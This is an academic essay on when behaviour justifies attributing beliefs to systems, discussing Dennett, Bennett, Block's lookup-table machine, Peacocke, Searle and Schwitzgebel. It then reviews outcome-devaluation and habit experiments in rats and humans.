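In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asks why anyone should explain behaviour by thoughts and wants when chemistry goes deeper and can be more precise. He considers four answers. The first is that chemistry can't explain some of our movements, which he says nobody now believes. The second is that we often don't know the chemical explanation, which is true of us but not of the Martians. The third is that we need no justification and may describe things as we please, but then we could attribute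 thoughts and wants to a thermostat and, it seems, to everything else. He prefers the fourth, that an explanation by thoughts and wants can unite behaviour that has no single chemical explanation. He calls the requirement that it do so the unity condition, which the chameleon may fail.

Bennett makes this more precise by asking what the occasions for the behaviour have in common. Imagine a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. Every occasion involves the same kind of stimulus and the same kind of movement, so we can describe them all without mentioning food, let alone thoughts about it. In another animal, the occasions may have nothing in common except that the animal has evidence of something it can do to get food. We then have to mention getting food to describe them as a group, and Bennett thinks this entitles us to say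 that the animal is thinking about it.

One might object that a Martian could treat an animal's whole nervous system as a single mechanism, so nothing would ever meet the condition. Bennett's wording partly answers this. The mechanical account must cover *just* the behaviour in question, whereas the laws that govern the nervous system also cover sneezing and falling asleep. The account must also describe the stimuli and movements by their intrinsic features, with at most a few adjustable quantities. People could disagree about how many count as "a few", and Bennett accepts that the boundary is vague. But the condition doesn't depend on who is watching. Even if a Martian could explain each of the animal's meals separately, and more deeply than we can, there would still be no single mechanism that produced them all.

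The American philosopher Fred Dretske denied for a different reason that such devices are agents. He held that an agent's thoughts must explain what it does. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room cools, so it carries information about the temperature, and it also controls the boiler. But it controls the boiler because an engineer connected it that way. Suppose instead that a bird gets sick after eating an orange butterfly and then leaves orange butterflies alone. Its perception of orange controls its behaviour because of what that colour has meant in its experience. This too is a fact about the system and its history, and it stays true however good a Martian is at physics.

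All sides agree that the thermostat will turn the boiler on at 66 degrees. McCarthy and Dennett are right that it behaves somewhat like a person who gets up to light a fire. But that likeness is weak evidence of belief, because the rule about the switch predicts everything that attributing beliefs to the thermostat would predict, and does so more simply. Bennett is right to count behaviour as evidence of belief only if attributing beliefs does better than the simplest description without them.

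### Enriching the thermostat

Dennett himself calls the ordinary thermostat about as poor an example of an intentional system as anyone could find interesting. For the sake of argument, he allows it about half a dozen beliefs, including some about the room's temperature, some about whether the boiler is running, and one that the way to warm the room is to turn on the boiler. But the thermostat has no concept of heat or boilers, so he removes those words. The thermostat can then believe only that some thing A is too F or too G, and that it should do K to make A more F.

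Nothing inside the device determines what these letters stand for. "A is too G" originally meant that the room was too cold, but A could equally be the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Each sense or ability that Dennett adds to the device narrows what the sentence could be about.

| What the device has | What being "too G" must now fit |
|---|---|
| One sensor and one switch | Almost any quantity that a sensor can register and a switch can change |
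| An eye that recognises huddled, shivering people | Something that makes people huddle and shiver |
| An ear, so that people can tell it how cold they are | Something that people feel and talk about |
| Enough geography to draw conclusions about Winnipeg in December | Something that depends on place and season |
| The ability to buy boiler fuel and check the weather stripping | Something that burning fuel and sealing gaps can cure |

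The eye rules out the water tank and the speed of the train, but not fear, because frightened people also huddle and shiver. But people in Winnipeg aren't especially frightened in December, and sealing the windows wouldn't make frightened people less afraid. By the last row, it is hard to think of anything except cold that fits.

The additions also make the device more complicated inside. Dennett specifies that its eye must be able to recognise many things, not just shivering. The device can now register that the room is cold from several kinds of input, and that state can affect several of its actions, such as whether it orders fuel. In the original thermostat, the corresponding state only worked a switch.

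Dennett describes the result as a constraint that runs in two directions. If we hold the device in one state, it will work properly only in a very specific environment. If we leave it free to change and move it elsewhere, it will detect the difference and enter a state that suits its new surroundings. Both directions matter, and a good lock satisfies only the first. It opens for one key in many thousands, but it doesn't adjust to a different key. The simple thermostat, by contrast, is so unspecific about its environment that we can attach it to a water tank and it will go on opening and closing its switch as before.

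Even a person's inner states don't by themselves settle which particular things they are about. Dennett borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Hilary Putnam about Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except for some difference that nobody there could detect. If you instantly took your double's place there, you would never know. Your belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in your own cellar, not the one on Twin Earth, because you are connected with that boiler. Similarly, the simple thermostat's state is about a particular boiler because the device is fastened to it. But you would notice a change of surroundings unless the new ones were a nearly perfect copy, whereas the thermostat's surroundings could be replaced by almost anything without its registering the change.

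The enriched thermostat also does well on Bennett's condition. It responds to the sight of shivering, to spoken complaints and to the date, which have nothing in common except that they are evidence of cold. It can turn on a boiler, order fuel or check for draughts, which have nothing in common except that they help to keep the room warm. No single mechanism links all of the evidence to all of the actions. Bennett and Dennett therefore have little reason to disagree about this device, although they disagree about the ordinary wall thermostat. Dretske could still object that if engineers installed every connection, the device acts as it does because of what they knew about cold. On his account, it would come closer to being an agent if it had learned for itself that shivering people want the heating on.

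Someone might also accept that the additions settle what the device's states would be about if they were beliefs, but deny that the additions make those states beliefs. Dennett thinks there is nothing further to find, but his account of how the possibilities narrow doesn't prove that. A person who thinks a believer needs something else, such as a history of learning, can accept everything in the table.

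### Clams, apple trees and lightning

Dennett says there is "no magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it. Fancier thermostats have more demanding representations, household robots would have still more demanding ones, and people are at the far end of the range. He adds that people are so far from thermostats that we learn hardly anything about how a human being works inside by understanding a thermostat.

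Bennett also thinks that talk of beliefs can be justified to different degrees. His condition strongly supports such talk when a pattern of behaviour draws on thousands of mechanisms, and supports it only weakly in many cases in between. But he points out that some things don't qualify even to a small degree, and he thinks the thermostat is one of them. Similarly, a man with a full head of hair is not even slightly bald, although there is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins.

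Dennett says that a clam keeps its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed. If the clam shuts in response to one kind of stimulus and opens after a fixed time, Bennett would treat it like the creature with the tentacles. If it responds to many different signs of danger, it has a low place on his scale, even though its only response is to shut.

Apple trees are a weaker case for belief. If a variety that Dennett calls cautious is simply one that needs more warm weather before it blossoms, then that description covers everything the tree does. It is also more useful to a gardener, who can compare it with weather records. Dennett still places the tree near the bottom of the scale of believers, beside the thermostat, but on Bennett's view it has no beliefs at all.

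Lightning has the weakest claim of all to having beliefs. Dennett's electrician spoke of tricking it, but it has no senses to deceive. By McCarthy's standard, attributing a belief must help to distinguish a thing's present state from other states it might be in, and a flash of lightning has no lasting state that could be a belief about the best path. Even Dennett, who thinks the strategy works a little for lightning, allows that in the worst cases it may work "for the wrong reasons".

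## Can a system be predictable through beliefs and still have none?

When Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful, people who have never seen the play can use that belief to predict that Othello will turn against her. But the actor playing Othello doesn't believe this about the woman who plays his wife, and he turns on her because he has learned the part.

So "predictable through a process involving beliefs" can describe either the forecaster's reasoning or whatever makes the system act. Here, a belief about an unfaithful wife is part of the forecaster's reasoning but not part of what makes the system act. The reverse can also happen, as with the neighbour who predicts a woman's departure from her past mornings alone, although her beliefs help cause her to leave.

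Anyone who watched the actor for longer would see that he was acting, because he chats happily with his stage wife in the interval. It is harder to say whether a system could behave as a believer would in *every* possible situation and still have no beliefs. If it could, the measures proposed by Orseau and colleagues and by MacDermott and colleagues would not distinguish it from a believer, because they give the same score to any two systems that behave identically in the same environment. A high score shows at most that a certain way of reasoning works well for a forecaster. Biehl and Virgo's test does look inside a machine, but any deterministic machine can pass it under a contrived interpretation.

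### A machine that looks up every reply

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a system that is meant to behave like a thinker without being one. He is arguing against a behavioural view of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considers defining intelligence without a judge, as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. The definition refers to a capacity because a paralysed person, or a clever one who plays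 dumb, can think without showing it.

Block then imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine uses the list as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
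3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

An observer can predict this machine by treating it as Aunt Bertha. If the judge says his sister has just had twins, the observer can expect the machine to congratulate him. If he says ten minutes later that he has bought the baby a hat, she can expect a joke or a question about the other baby. She makes these predictions before the replies appear, so her interpretation isn't trivial like the one about the lectern. But Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and no mental states at all.

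The machine could do more than type. Suppose a robot's eyes work like a camera that takes black-and-white pictures made of dots. There are only finitely many such pictures, so there are only finitely many sequences of them in a given time. If its other senses are similar, the programmers could in principle list every sequence of inputs the robot might receive and store a suitable movement for each. The robot would then act as sensibly as a person in every situation, and an observer could predict its behaviour from its surroundings just as she predicts people's.

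Block's case is a counterexample to the premise that a system must have beliefs if its actual and possible behaviour is reliably predictable through beliefs. It doesn't count against the claim that such behaviour is good evidence of belief. Block claims only that some ways of producing behaviour rule out thought, and that looking up every reply in a table is one of them. He doesn't think that a believer must be built like a human being. He imagines Martians who trade with us and whose films we enjoy, but whose psychology turns out to work on quite different engineering principles, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they think.

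To support this, Block tells a story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. Jones is using each grandmaster's moves against the other, and once we learn this, we stop taking his moves as a sign of his own ability. However, Block doesn't think the lookup machine is unintelligent because it copies. If the same machine had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy, he would still deny that it thinks, because its information processing is so elementary.

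### Does it matter that the machine could not exist?

Block works out roughly how large the table would have to be. The psychologist George Miller and his colleagues estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, arbitrarily as he admits, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

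(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, by the usual estimate. The programmers could save space by arranging the conversations as a tree, which stores each shared opening once and a single reply to each of the judge's remarks. Since fifty of the hundred sentences are the judge's, the tree would have about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, branches. Even if every atom could hold a whole branch, the machine would run out of room at the judge's sixth sentence, when the number of branches reaches 10⁹⁰.

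Block replies that his machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This reply works against interpretationism as Byrne formulates it, since a formula that we are supposed to know by reflecting on the concept of belief must also hold for imaginary cases. Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, defends interpretationism but agrees with Block here. She argues that if our concept of thought does not depend on what goes on inside a thinker, we would need a special reason to make it depend on what is physically possible inside one.

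The size of the table matters much more if predictability is only supposed to be *evidence* of belief. Nobody will ever meet a machine that holds 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, so when something converses sensibly for an hour on whatever subject the judge chooses, we can be sure it isn't looking up whole conversations. The mere possibility of such a table therefore hardly weakens the evidence. Block suggests smaller versions, in which the programmers limit the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or copy a person who rambles and doesn't listen, using a few small trees and some of Weizenbaum's tricks. But it would be hard to predict such a machine in detail by attributing beliefs to it, so it would be a weaker counterexample to Dennett's view than the full table.

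In 1978, Dennett responded to an earlier version of the paper by proposing to define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that doesn't need explosively more resources as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the definition now includes a condition on inner processing. He also thinks the condition is ambiguous. If a system must avoid explosive growth altogether, human beings may fail, since our methods may only delay it long enough to be useful. If delaying it is enough, a version of Block's machine might pass.

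Block adds an example that doesn't depend on a table. A computer could store a description of all the particles in your body, calculate how they would respond to each stimulus, and move a robot accordingly. It would keep solving the same equations, so a longer conversation needn't cause a combinatorial explosion. In his view, when the robot behaves as you do when you do philosophy, it is really computing the paths of particles. He says only that it is "arguably" unintelligent, and admits that he hasn't given the full argument.

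### A body controlled from Mars

Christopher Peacocke gives a similar example in *Sense and Content* (1983). He imagines an ordinary human body, which he calls The Body, with no brain in its skull. Radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars, where intelligent Martians have stored a vast but finite number of conditional statements specifying what a typical human being would do given a certain past and present stimulation. The Body therefore behaves as a human being would in any circumstances. Peacocke concludes that it has no beliefs or desires and is just "a Martian marionette".

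Byrne argues that the example needs neither Mars nor the Martians. If we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it in The Body's head, he says, our considered opinion of The Body's mental life ought to stay the same. He has a further reason for leaving the Martians out. Suppose that a body can't have beliefs if a thinking being controls it. An interpreter would then have to know whether the Martians think before she could decide whether The Body has beliefs. But the Martians might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians, and so on, so she could never decide.

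Without the Martians, we are left with Peacocke's own diagnosis, which is that The Body and its computer contain no states related to one another as we ordinarily take belief, experience, memory and intention to be. He attacks the same premise as Block but sets a stronger requirement, since Block only says that one sort of inner process rules out thought, while Peacocke says that a believer needs inner states of a certain sort.

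Dennett replied in a 2009 paper, which Cameron discusses, that if the computer controls only The Body, then The Body is a person whose silicon brain is somewhere else. If the computer coordinates many bodies, he says, the program is the agent and the bodies are its puppets. This deals well with the distance between computer and body, but as Cameron points out, it ignores the feature that Peacocke thought important. Peacocke accepts that a brain could think while connected to its body by radio, but he doubts that this computer does what a brain does.

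### Real beliefs and "as-if" beliefs

We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argues that such remarks prove nothing about the door, and that we make them because we build tools to serve our own purposes. He later called what we attribute to the door "as-if" intentionality, where intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief about rain is about rain. If a gardener says that his lawn is thirsty, we can predict that it will do better with water, even though the lawn doesn't want any.

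Searle attacks the step from "it is useful to speak as if this thing had beliefs" to "it has beliefs". The door and the lawn are enough to show that this step can fail, so he doesn't need a machine that behaves perfectly. But the distinction between real and as-if beliefs isn't enough to settle whether a more complicated system has real ones. For that, we need to know what real beliefs have that as-if beliefs lack. The lawn lacks almost everything, including senses, but someone who says Block's robot has only as-if beliefs still has to say what is missing.

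Searle's answer depends on how the behaviour is produced. He grants that if a robot behaved just like a human being, we would credit it with beliefs until we had some reason not to, but he thinks learning that a formal program produced the behaviour would give us such a reason. He argues that a person who knows no Chinese could follow rules for handling Chinese symbols, and give perfect answers, without understanding a word. Block thinks this conclusion is too general. In his view, a system that manipulates symbols by rules can be intelligent if the causal relations among its states mirror those among our mental states.

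### Do the beliefs belong to the programmers?

Block says that all the intelligence his machine shows is that of its programmers. A defender of interpretationism might use this remark to argue that observers who attribute beliefs to the machine are right that there are beliefs behind its replies, and wrong only about who has them.

This doesn't fit the conversation about the twins. The programmers wrote a reply to the judge's remark that his sister has had twins, as they did for every other remark, but they never met him and none of them believes that she has. They may all be dead by the time he types it. Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio, where the person who thinks up the answers has to hear the questions. So if anything other than the judge has the belief about the twins in this conversation, it must be the machine.

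Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) uses the programmers in a subtler argument. He agrees with Block that the machine has no intelligence, but denies that its inner processes are the reason. According to Cameron, he compares it to Christian in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who woos Roxane with lines that Cyrano whispers to him from under the balcony. Christian can speak beautifully only while somebody supplies the words, so he has no poetic ability. Likewise, the machine gives good answers only because the programmers put them in, and it would have given silly ones if they had chosen to put those in instead. An ordinary observer could discover this from the machine's history, without opening it up.

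Cameron replies that any thinker's abilities depend on the good working order of whatever supports those abilities. A person whose brain had developed differently might also talk nonsense. She argues that once somebody has built the machine, its ability to respond sensibly is as stable and general as ours. She also notes that some religious believers hold that God settled all their thoughts in advance, without concluding that they never think. Block's accidental version of the machine is a further problem for Ben-Yami, because it has no suspicious history to discover.

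Cameron concludes that the machine and The Body are just very strange thinkers. Following the philosopher William Child, she suspects that people resist this because they picture someone consciously consulting a table, like a person who reads out Chinese replies from a list and could do this without understanding them. But the robot doesn't consciously consult its table, any more than we consult our neurons, and it would say that its ideas simply come to it. She adds that people have a long record of wrongly denying minds to those unlike them.

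This is a fair warning about intuitions, but it doesn't answer Block's argument that the processing is too simple. A single memory of the twins leads Aunt Bertha to congratulate the judge now and to ask about the second baby later. In the machine, these two replies are separate entries in a table. A programmer could delete the question without changing the congratulations or any other reply that shows an awareness of twins. The machine keeps a record of the conversation so far, but it has no single state that plays the role of Aunt Bertha's memory.

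### Pure and supplemented interpretationism

An interpretationist who is unwilling to call the robot a believer can add a condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe a distinction they credit to Child. *Pure* interpretationism holds that being suitably interpretable as having certain beliefs is sufficient for having them, while *supplemented* interpretationism holds that this is sufficient only if certain background conditions also hold.

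Some pure versions of interpretationism might count a thermometer as a believer. Interpretationists such as Dennett avoid this by requiring that we can explain the system *better* by attributing beliefs to it than by treating it as a physical system or an artefact. This condition excludes the thermometer but not Block's robot. Someone could treat the robot as an artefact and predict it perfectly from its table, but she would need 10⁷⁵⁰ branches to make the predictions she could make by attributing beliefs to it and using a few facts about Aunt Bertha.

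The added condition has to mention what is inside the robot in order to exclude it. Byrne sees no difficulty in principle with this. If we would stop attributing beliefs to somebody after discovering that they are a hollow shell controlled from Mars, then we can let the ideal interpreter know about it too.

It is difficult to choose the right condition. Ruling out lookup tables excludes one example, but Block's particle-computing robot has no table. Block complains that if we keep adding conditions to exclude counterexamples, we can never be sure that another one won't require a further condition. Cameron doesn't count a supplemented view as interpretationism at all, because she thinks the whole point of the theory is that interpretability is enough. Whatever we call the view, anyone who adds a condition on inner workings has accepted that a forecaster can successfully predict a system's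 behaviour by attributing beliefs it doesn't have.

### From a pattern in behaviour to a pattern in the brain

Dennett distinguishes two claims. The first is that talk of beliefs picks out a real pattern in behaviour, and the second is that a roughly matching pattern inside the brain produces it. If the second claim were true, there would be a distinct inner state for each belief, with parts corresponding to the words that express it, and these states would interact much as premises do in an argument. He thinks the evidence for the pattern in behaviour is beyond doubt, while the matching pattern in the brain is a good but unproven hypothesis. We can doubt the second claim without doubting the first.

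He bases his argument for the inner pattern on combinatorial explosion. When engineers build systems with richer behaviour, a small increase in what the system must handle, such as ten per cent more words to recognise, tends to make its insides orders of magnitude more complicated. The brain is finite and compact, even with its billions of cells, yet it works fast and keeps learning new words and theories almost without limit. It must therefore use an economical way of representing things that it can extend indefinitely. He says the case for a language of thought comes down to asking "what else could it be?", since human language is the only such system that we know of.

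Suppose a robot receptionist has to tell visitors which of twenty rooms each of twenty employees is in. There are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, possible arrangements, and a robot with a separate set of answers for each would need that many sets. A robot that kept one record per employee would need only twenty records and some rules for using them. When Anna moved to room 4, this robot would change a single record and then answer differently when visitors asked where Anna was, who was in room 4, or whether anyone was with Peter. The record would do much of what we expect a belief about Anna to do.

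If a small system is predictable through beliefs over a very wide range of situations, it probably has inner states that it reuses for different purposes. But this is an inference about how real systems work, and it doesn't show that a lookup table is inconceivable. The step from compact representation to a *language* of thought is weaker still, because the receptionist's records could equally be pins on a floor plan. Dennett himself says that the failure to imagine an alternative is a reason to pursue the hypothesis, not to assume it, and he notes that every detailed model proposed by 1981 ran into a combinatorial explosion of its own.

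Dennett also says that we first find that the intentional stance works on a system, and then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations. We don't start by looking for representations and then grant beliefs to whatever has them. In his view, a state could only be a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of a system on which the stance works.

### Are beliefs on the surface?

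In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel denies that belief depends on deep inner architecture. Superficialism about a property is the view that readily observed facts entirely determine whether something has it. He counts Dennett's and Davidson's interpretationism as superficialist. On such views, if a figure made of solid balsa wood always acted exactly like a person who finds plaid dungarees hideous, it would believe that they are hideous. He accepts that no such figure is physically possible.

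Schwitzgebel's own version has a broader view of the surface. It includes dispositions to have conscious feelings and further thoughts, as well as dispositions to behave in certain ways, but not neurons or low-level mechanisms. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted on seeing them, and to think a little less of a friend who wears them. These dispositions hold only if nothing interferes, so a kind person may keep quiet about the friend's new purchase. Schwitzgebel compares belief to a personality trait. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in being outgoing, whatever the cause.

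He asks us to imagine an alien whose inner workings are as unlike ours as possible, but who recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, feels what we would feel, and would buy them only as a joke. Most of us would say it believes the dungarees are hideous. He then asks us to imagine a creature whose inner workings are as close as possible to ours but who has none of these dispositions. We would say it doesn't believe the dungarees are hideous.

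Schwitzgebel also considers what we want the word "belief" for. Suppose we reserved it for creatures with our own architecture and said that other creatures with the same dispositions only "schmelieve" things. We mostly care about what our friends will do, feel and conclude. We would therefore soon want a word for what the two groups have in common, and he thinks "belief" already is that word.

A representationalist can accept much of this. She doesn't have to require human neurons, so she can count the alien as a believer if its unfamiliar states play the right roles. She can also agree about the creature without the dispositions, because a state that never affects what anyone says or does isn't playing the role of a belief. We need a term for systems that behave alike, as the invented word shows, but we may also need one for systems with similar internal workings. To explain why a false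 belief survives correction, for instance, we have to ask how the believer stores it.

The two views differ more sharply over Block's machine. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set out three conditions that a creature must meet to have beliefs and desires, according to Jerry Fodor's version of representationalism. It must have inner states that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. These states must have causal powers. And the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them, such as that people do what they believe will get them what they want.

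The machine's stored sentences fail the third condition, though they might seem to meet the first two easily, since the machine is full of sentences that cause its replies. If the programmers have allowed for different life stories, one stored conversation may include "I have never been to Spain" and another "I grew up in Spain". The machine contains both and doesn't use either as a premise for working anything out. On this view, containing the right sentences isn't enough for belief, because the system must also use their content.

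Schwitzgebel's verdict on the machine would depend on whether it is conscious. He says that something with no conscious experience could at best be a borderline believer, since it would have an important part of the usual dispositions and lack another. His alien, which feels everything we would feel, therefore doesn't help us decide about the machine. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires consciousness. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs while being unsure whether they had experiences.

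### What evidence would each view accept?

Defenders of all these views use behaviour as evidence and usually draw the same conclusion from it. They disagree about what else could be relevant to whether a system has beliefs.

| View | Evidence for a belief | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Pure interpretationism** | The belief helps to predict what the system does and would do | Such predictions fail in suitable tests; finding a lookup table doesn't count |
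| **Supplemented interpretationism** | The same, together with signs that the added condition holds | Signs that the condition fails, such as a table that supplies every reply |
| **Schwitzgebel's superficialism** | Behaviour, further thoughts and conscious reactions typical of the belief | Contrary reactions, or none; low-level mechanisms matter only as clues to these |
| **Representationalism** | An inner state with the right content that helps to produce the behaviour | No inner state plays that role, however good the predictions |

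Evidence from inside a system can matter even to a pure interpretationist. Cameron imagines a woman who can't move a muscle. Her doctors believe she is in a coma, but she spends her days wondering whether the universe will go on expanding. If a brain scan showed normal activity, an interpretationist could say that it revealed what she could tell us if she had a way to communicate. A representationalist would say that the scan had detected signs of the thinking itself. Some paralysed people can already move a cursor using a computer connected to their brain. If the woman used such a connection to spell out an opinion about the fate of the universe, neither philosopher would doubt that the opinion was hers.

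## How do experiments tell belief-guided behaviour from other regular behaviour?

Suppose two hungry rats each press a lever that delivers food about twenty times a minute, day after day. The first presses because it wants food and believes that pressing will bring some. The sight of the lever triggers the second rat's pressing, regardless of the result. Anyone can predict today's session from yesterday's equally well for both rats. Assuming that each rat wants food and believes pressing will bring it would also correctly predict that both will press. To tell the rats apart, an experimenter has to change something that affects only the first rat's pressing.

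### The belief and desire criteria

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson defend a test they first proposed in 1990. They think we are entitled to explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it meets two criteria. The action must depend on a belief that it causes a certain outcome (the belief criterion) and on a desire for that outcome (the desire criterion). The criteria apply to one kind of action at a time, so an animal's lever pressing could meet them even if its running towards food does not.

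Heyes and Dickinson are strict because they think everyday psychology is very hard to prove wrong. People will readily explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light by what it wants. Behaviour that suits an animal's needs doesn't show that the animal has beliefs, because natural selection fits behaviour to an animal's usual surroundings whether or not beliefs produce it. For the same reason, ordinary trials with food on the left or right couldn't distinguish a belief about the food from a rule about its smell. Experimenters therefore need situations in which actions no longer have their usual effects.

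*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes one way to create such a situation, called contingency degradation. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then delivers the same pellets whether or not the rat presses. If the rat now presses less, its pressing depended on some record of what pressing achieves, as the belief criterion requires. To test the desire criterion, the experimenter keeps the link between pressing and food but makes the food unattractive.

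### Outcome devaluation

In its best-known form, the second test has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. With no lever available, the rat eats some of the food, and the experimenter then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After several such pairings it eats much less of the food.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing now produces nothing at all.

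A recent rat study, *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, shows how much work the second stage can involve. On one day the rats had 15 minutes with one food, followed by lithium chloride. On the other day they had 15 minutes with a different food, followed by harmless saline. The experimenters ran this two-day cycle five times, first in a separate room and then in the test chambers with the levers withdrawn.

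Psychologists call the third stage, in which presses no longer bring food, an extinction test. If the food still came, a rat might stop pressing simply because its last few presses had brought it something nasty. In this test, nothing unpleasant has ever followed a press, so a rat that presses less must be combining two things it learned on separate occasions: that the lever goes with this food, and that the food is now bad. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) similarly write in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that a change in the outcome's value should directly affect the action only if the animal knows how the action and outcome are connected and decides whether to act based on how much it values the outcome now.

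All rats press less as an extinction test goes on, so the experimenter also needs a comparison group. In Adams and Dickinson's (1981) *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing and received another kind free. The two foods came on different days in the first experiment and alternated strictly within each session in the second. Adams and Dickinson then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had earned and the control group an aversion to the free food. Both groups had therefore pressed for food and been sick after eating, and neither received food in the test. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group. A further test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

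The rule "when you see the lever, press it" can't explain this result, because the lever looked the same to both groups and pressing it had always produced food for both. Someone who attributed a belief about the lever and a changed desire for the food could have predicted the result.

Making a rat sick after it eats or drinks something may not be enough to change its desire for it. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which rats had a single bout of sickness after drinking sugar solution. The rats later pressed the lever less only if they had since tasted the sugar again. They propose that the sickness prepares a rat to find the sugar disgusting, but the rat discovers this only when it next tastes it. However, Robert Rescorla found a drop in responding even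 without a second taste.

To resolve the conflict, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar solution, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Eight rats had their injection straight after drinking, and eight had it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day both groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats injected straight away performed the second action less. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again made rats perform the first action less but did not change how often they performed the second. The action closest to the reward therefore seems to respond to the reward's new value by a different route from the earlier action.

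An experimenter who overlooked this could conclude that a rat's pressing didn't depend on its desires, when those desires hadn't yet changed. Heyes and Dickinson give a similar warning about thirst. Hungry rats that are made thirsty instead adjust how hard they work for sugar solution only if they have previously consumed both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. A failed test may mean that the action doesn't depend on a desire, or that the experimenter changed something other than the desire.

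### Equally regular, but a habit

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had short and extended training. *Investigating habits* explains his procedure, which again paired the food with sickness and then tested the rats without food. Rats that had trained little beyond learning the task pressed less for the devalued food, but rats with extended training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists call this persistent pressing a habit, meaning that the surroundings trigger it directly, whatever the value of its outcome.

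The habitual rat is as predictable as the other rat. It may be easier to predict, because a forecaster can extrapolate from its past behaviour without finding out whether it still wants the food. But a forecaster who predicts that it will stop pressing because it no longer wants the food will be wrong. The pressing counts as a habit because this prediction fails, not because it is regular.

The habitual rat may still have beliefs about the lever. Someone who changes a password in the evening may type the old one the next morning. She knows it no longer works, but her typing doesn't depend on that belief. Devaluation tests classify actions, so an animal that fails one may still act on its beliefs at other times.

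Habits may not come from practice alone. Dickinson argued in 1985 that a well-trained rat no longer notices that its rewards rise and fall with how fast it presses a lever. He cited evidence that habits can form even after little training if the rate of reward depends only weakly on the rate of pressing. He concluded that the same activity can be an action or a habit "depending upon the type of training it has received".

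Later results in rats are also mixed. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite of Adams's finding in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, six rats worked for sugar solution and seven for grain pellets, and each trial began when a lever slid into the chamber. After one session, all the rats pressed less if they had just eaten their fill of the food they worked for. With more sessions, the rats that worked for sugar became insensitive, but those that worked for pellets didn't. The groups were small, so this difference may not be reliable, but it suggests that the number of sessions isn't all that matters.

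Habits can also look intelligent. The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* learned to choose between two levers according to a signal. They kept choosing correctly after the experimenters devalued the food, and responded less only once they received the food again. An observer who saw only the correct choices might easily have taken them as evidence that the rats had a belief about which lever would produce food.

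### The trouble with producing habits in people

Until recently, only one published experiment had found that extended training made people less sensitive to devaluation. In that study, by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one day.

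De Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts to produce the same effect. In one, 74 Cambridge students learned to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. A white rectangle on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which the student could cancel by pressing the left pedal in time. The right side worked the same way. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the student that no more shocks would come there. A student acting out of habit would keep pressing the pedal on that side. Longer training did not produce stronger habits in this experiment or in the other four, which were a version with loud noises, a task with rewards, and two attempts to repeat the snack experiment.

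*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, a 2023 study, lists more failed attempts by other groups, but it did induce habits, using a game on people's own phones. Longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players were more likely to stay sensitive, although they had practised more and earned more rewards. A different test also failed to reveal habits in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025). In that test, responding came to prevent the reward instead of producing it.

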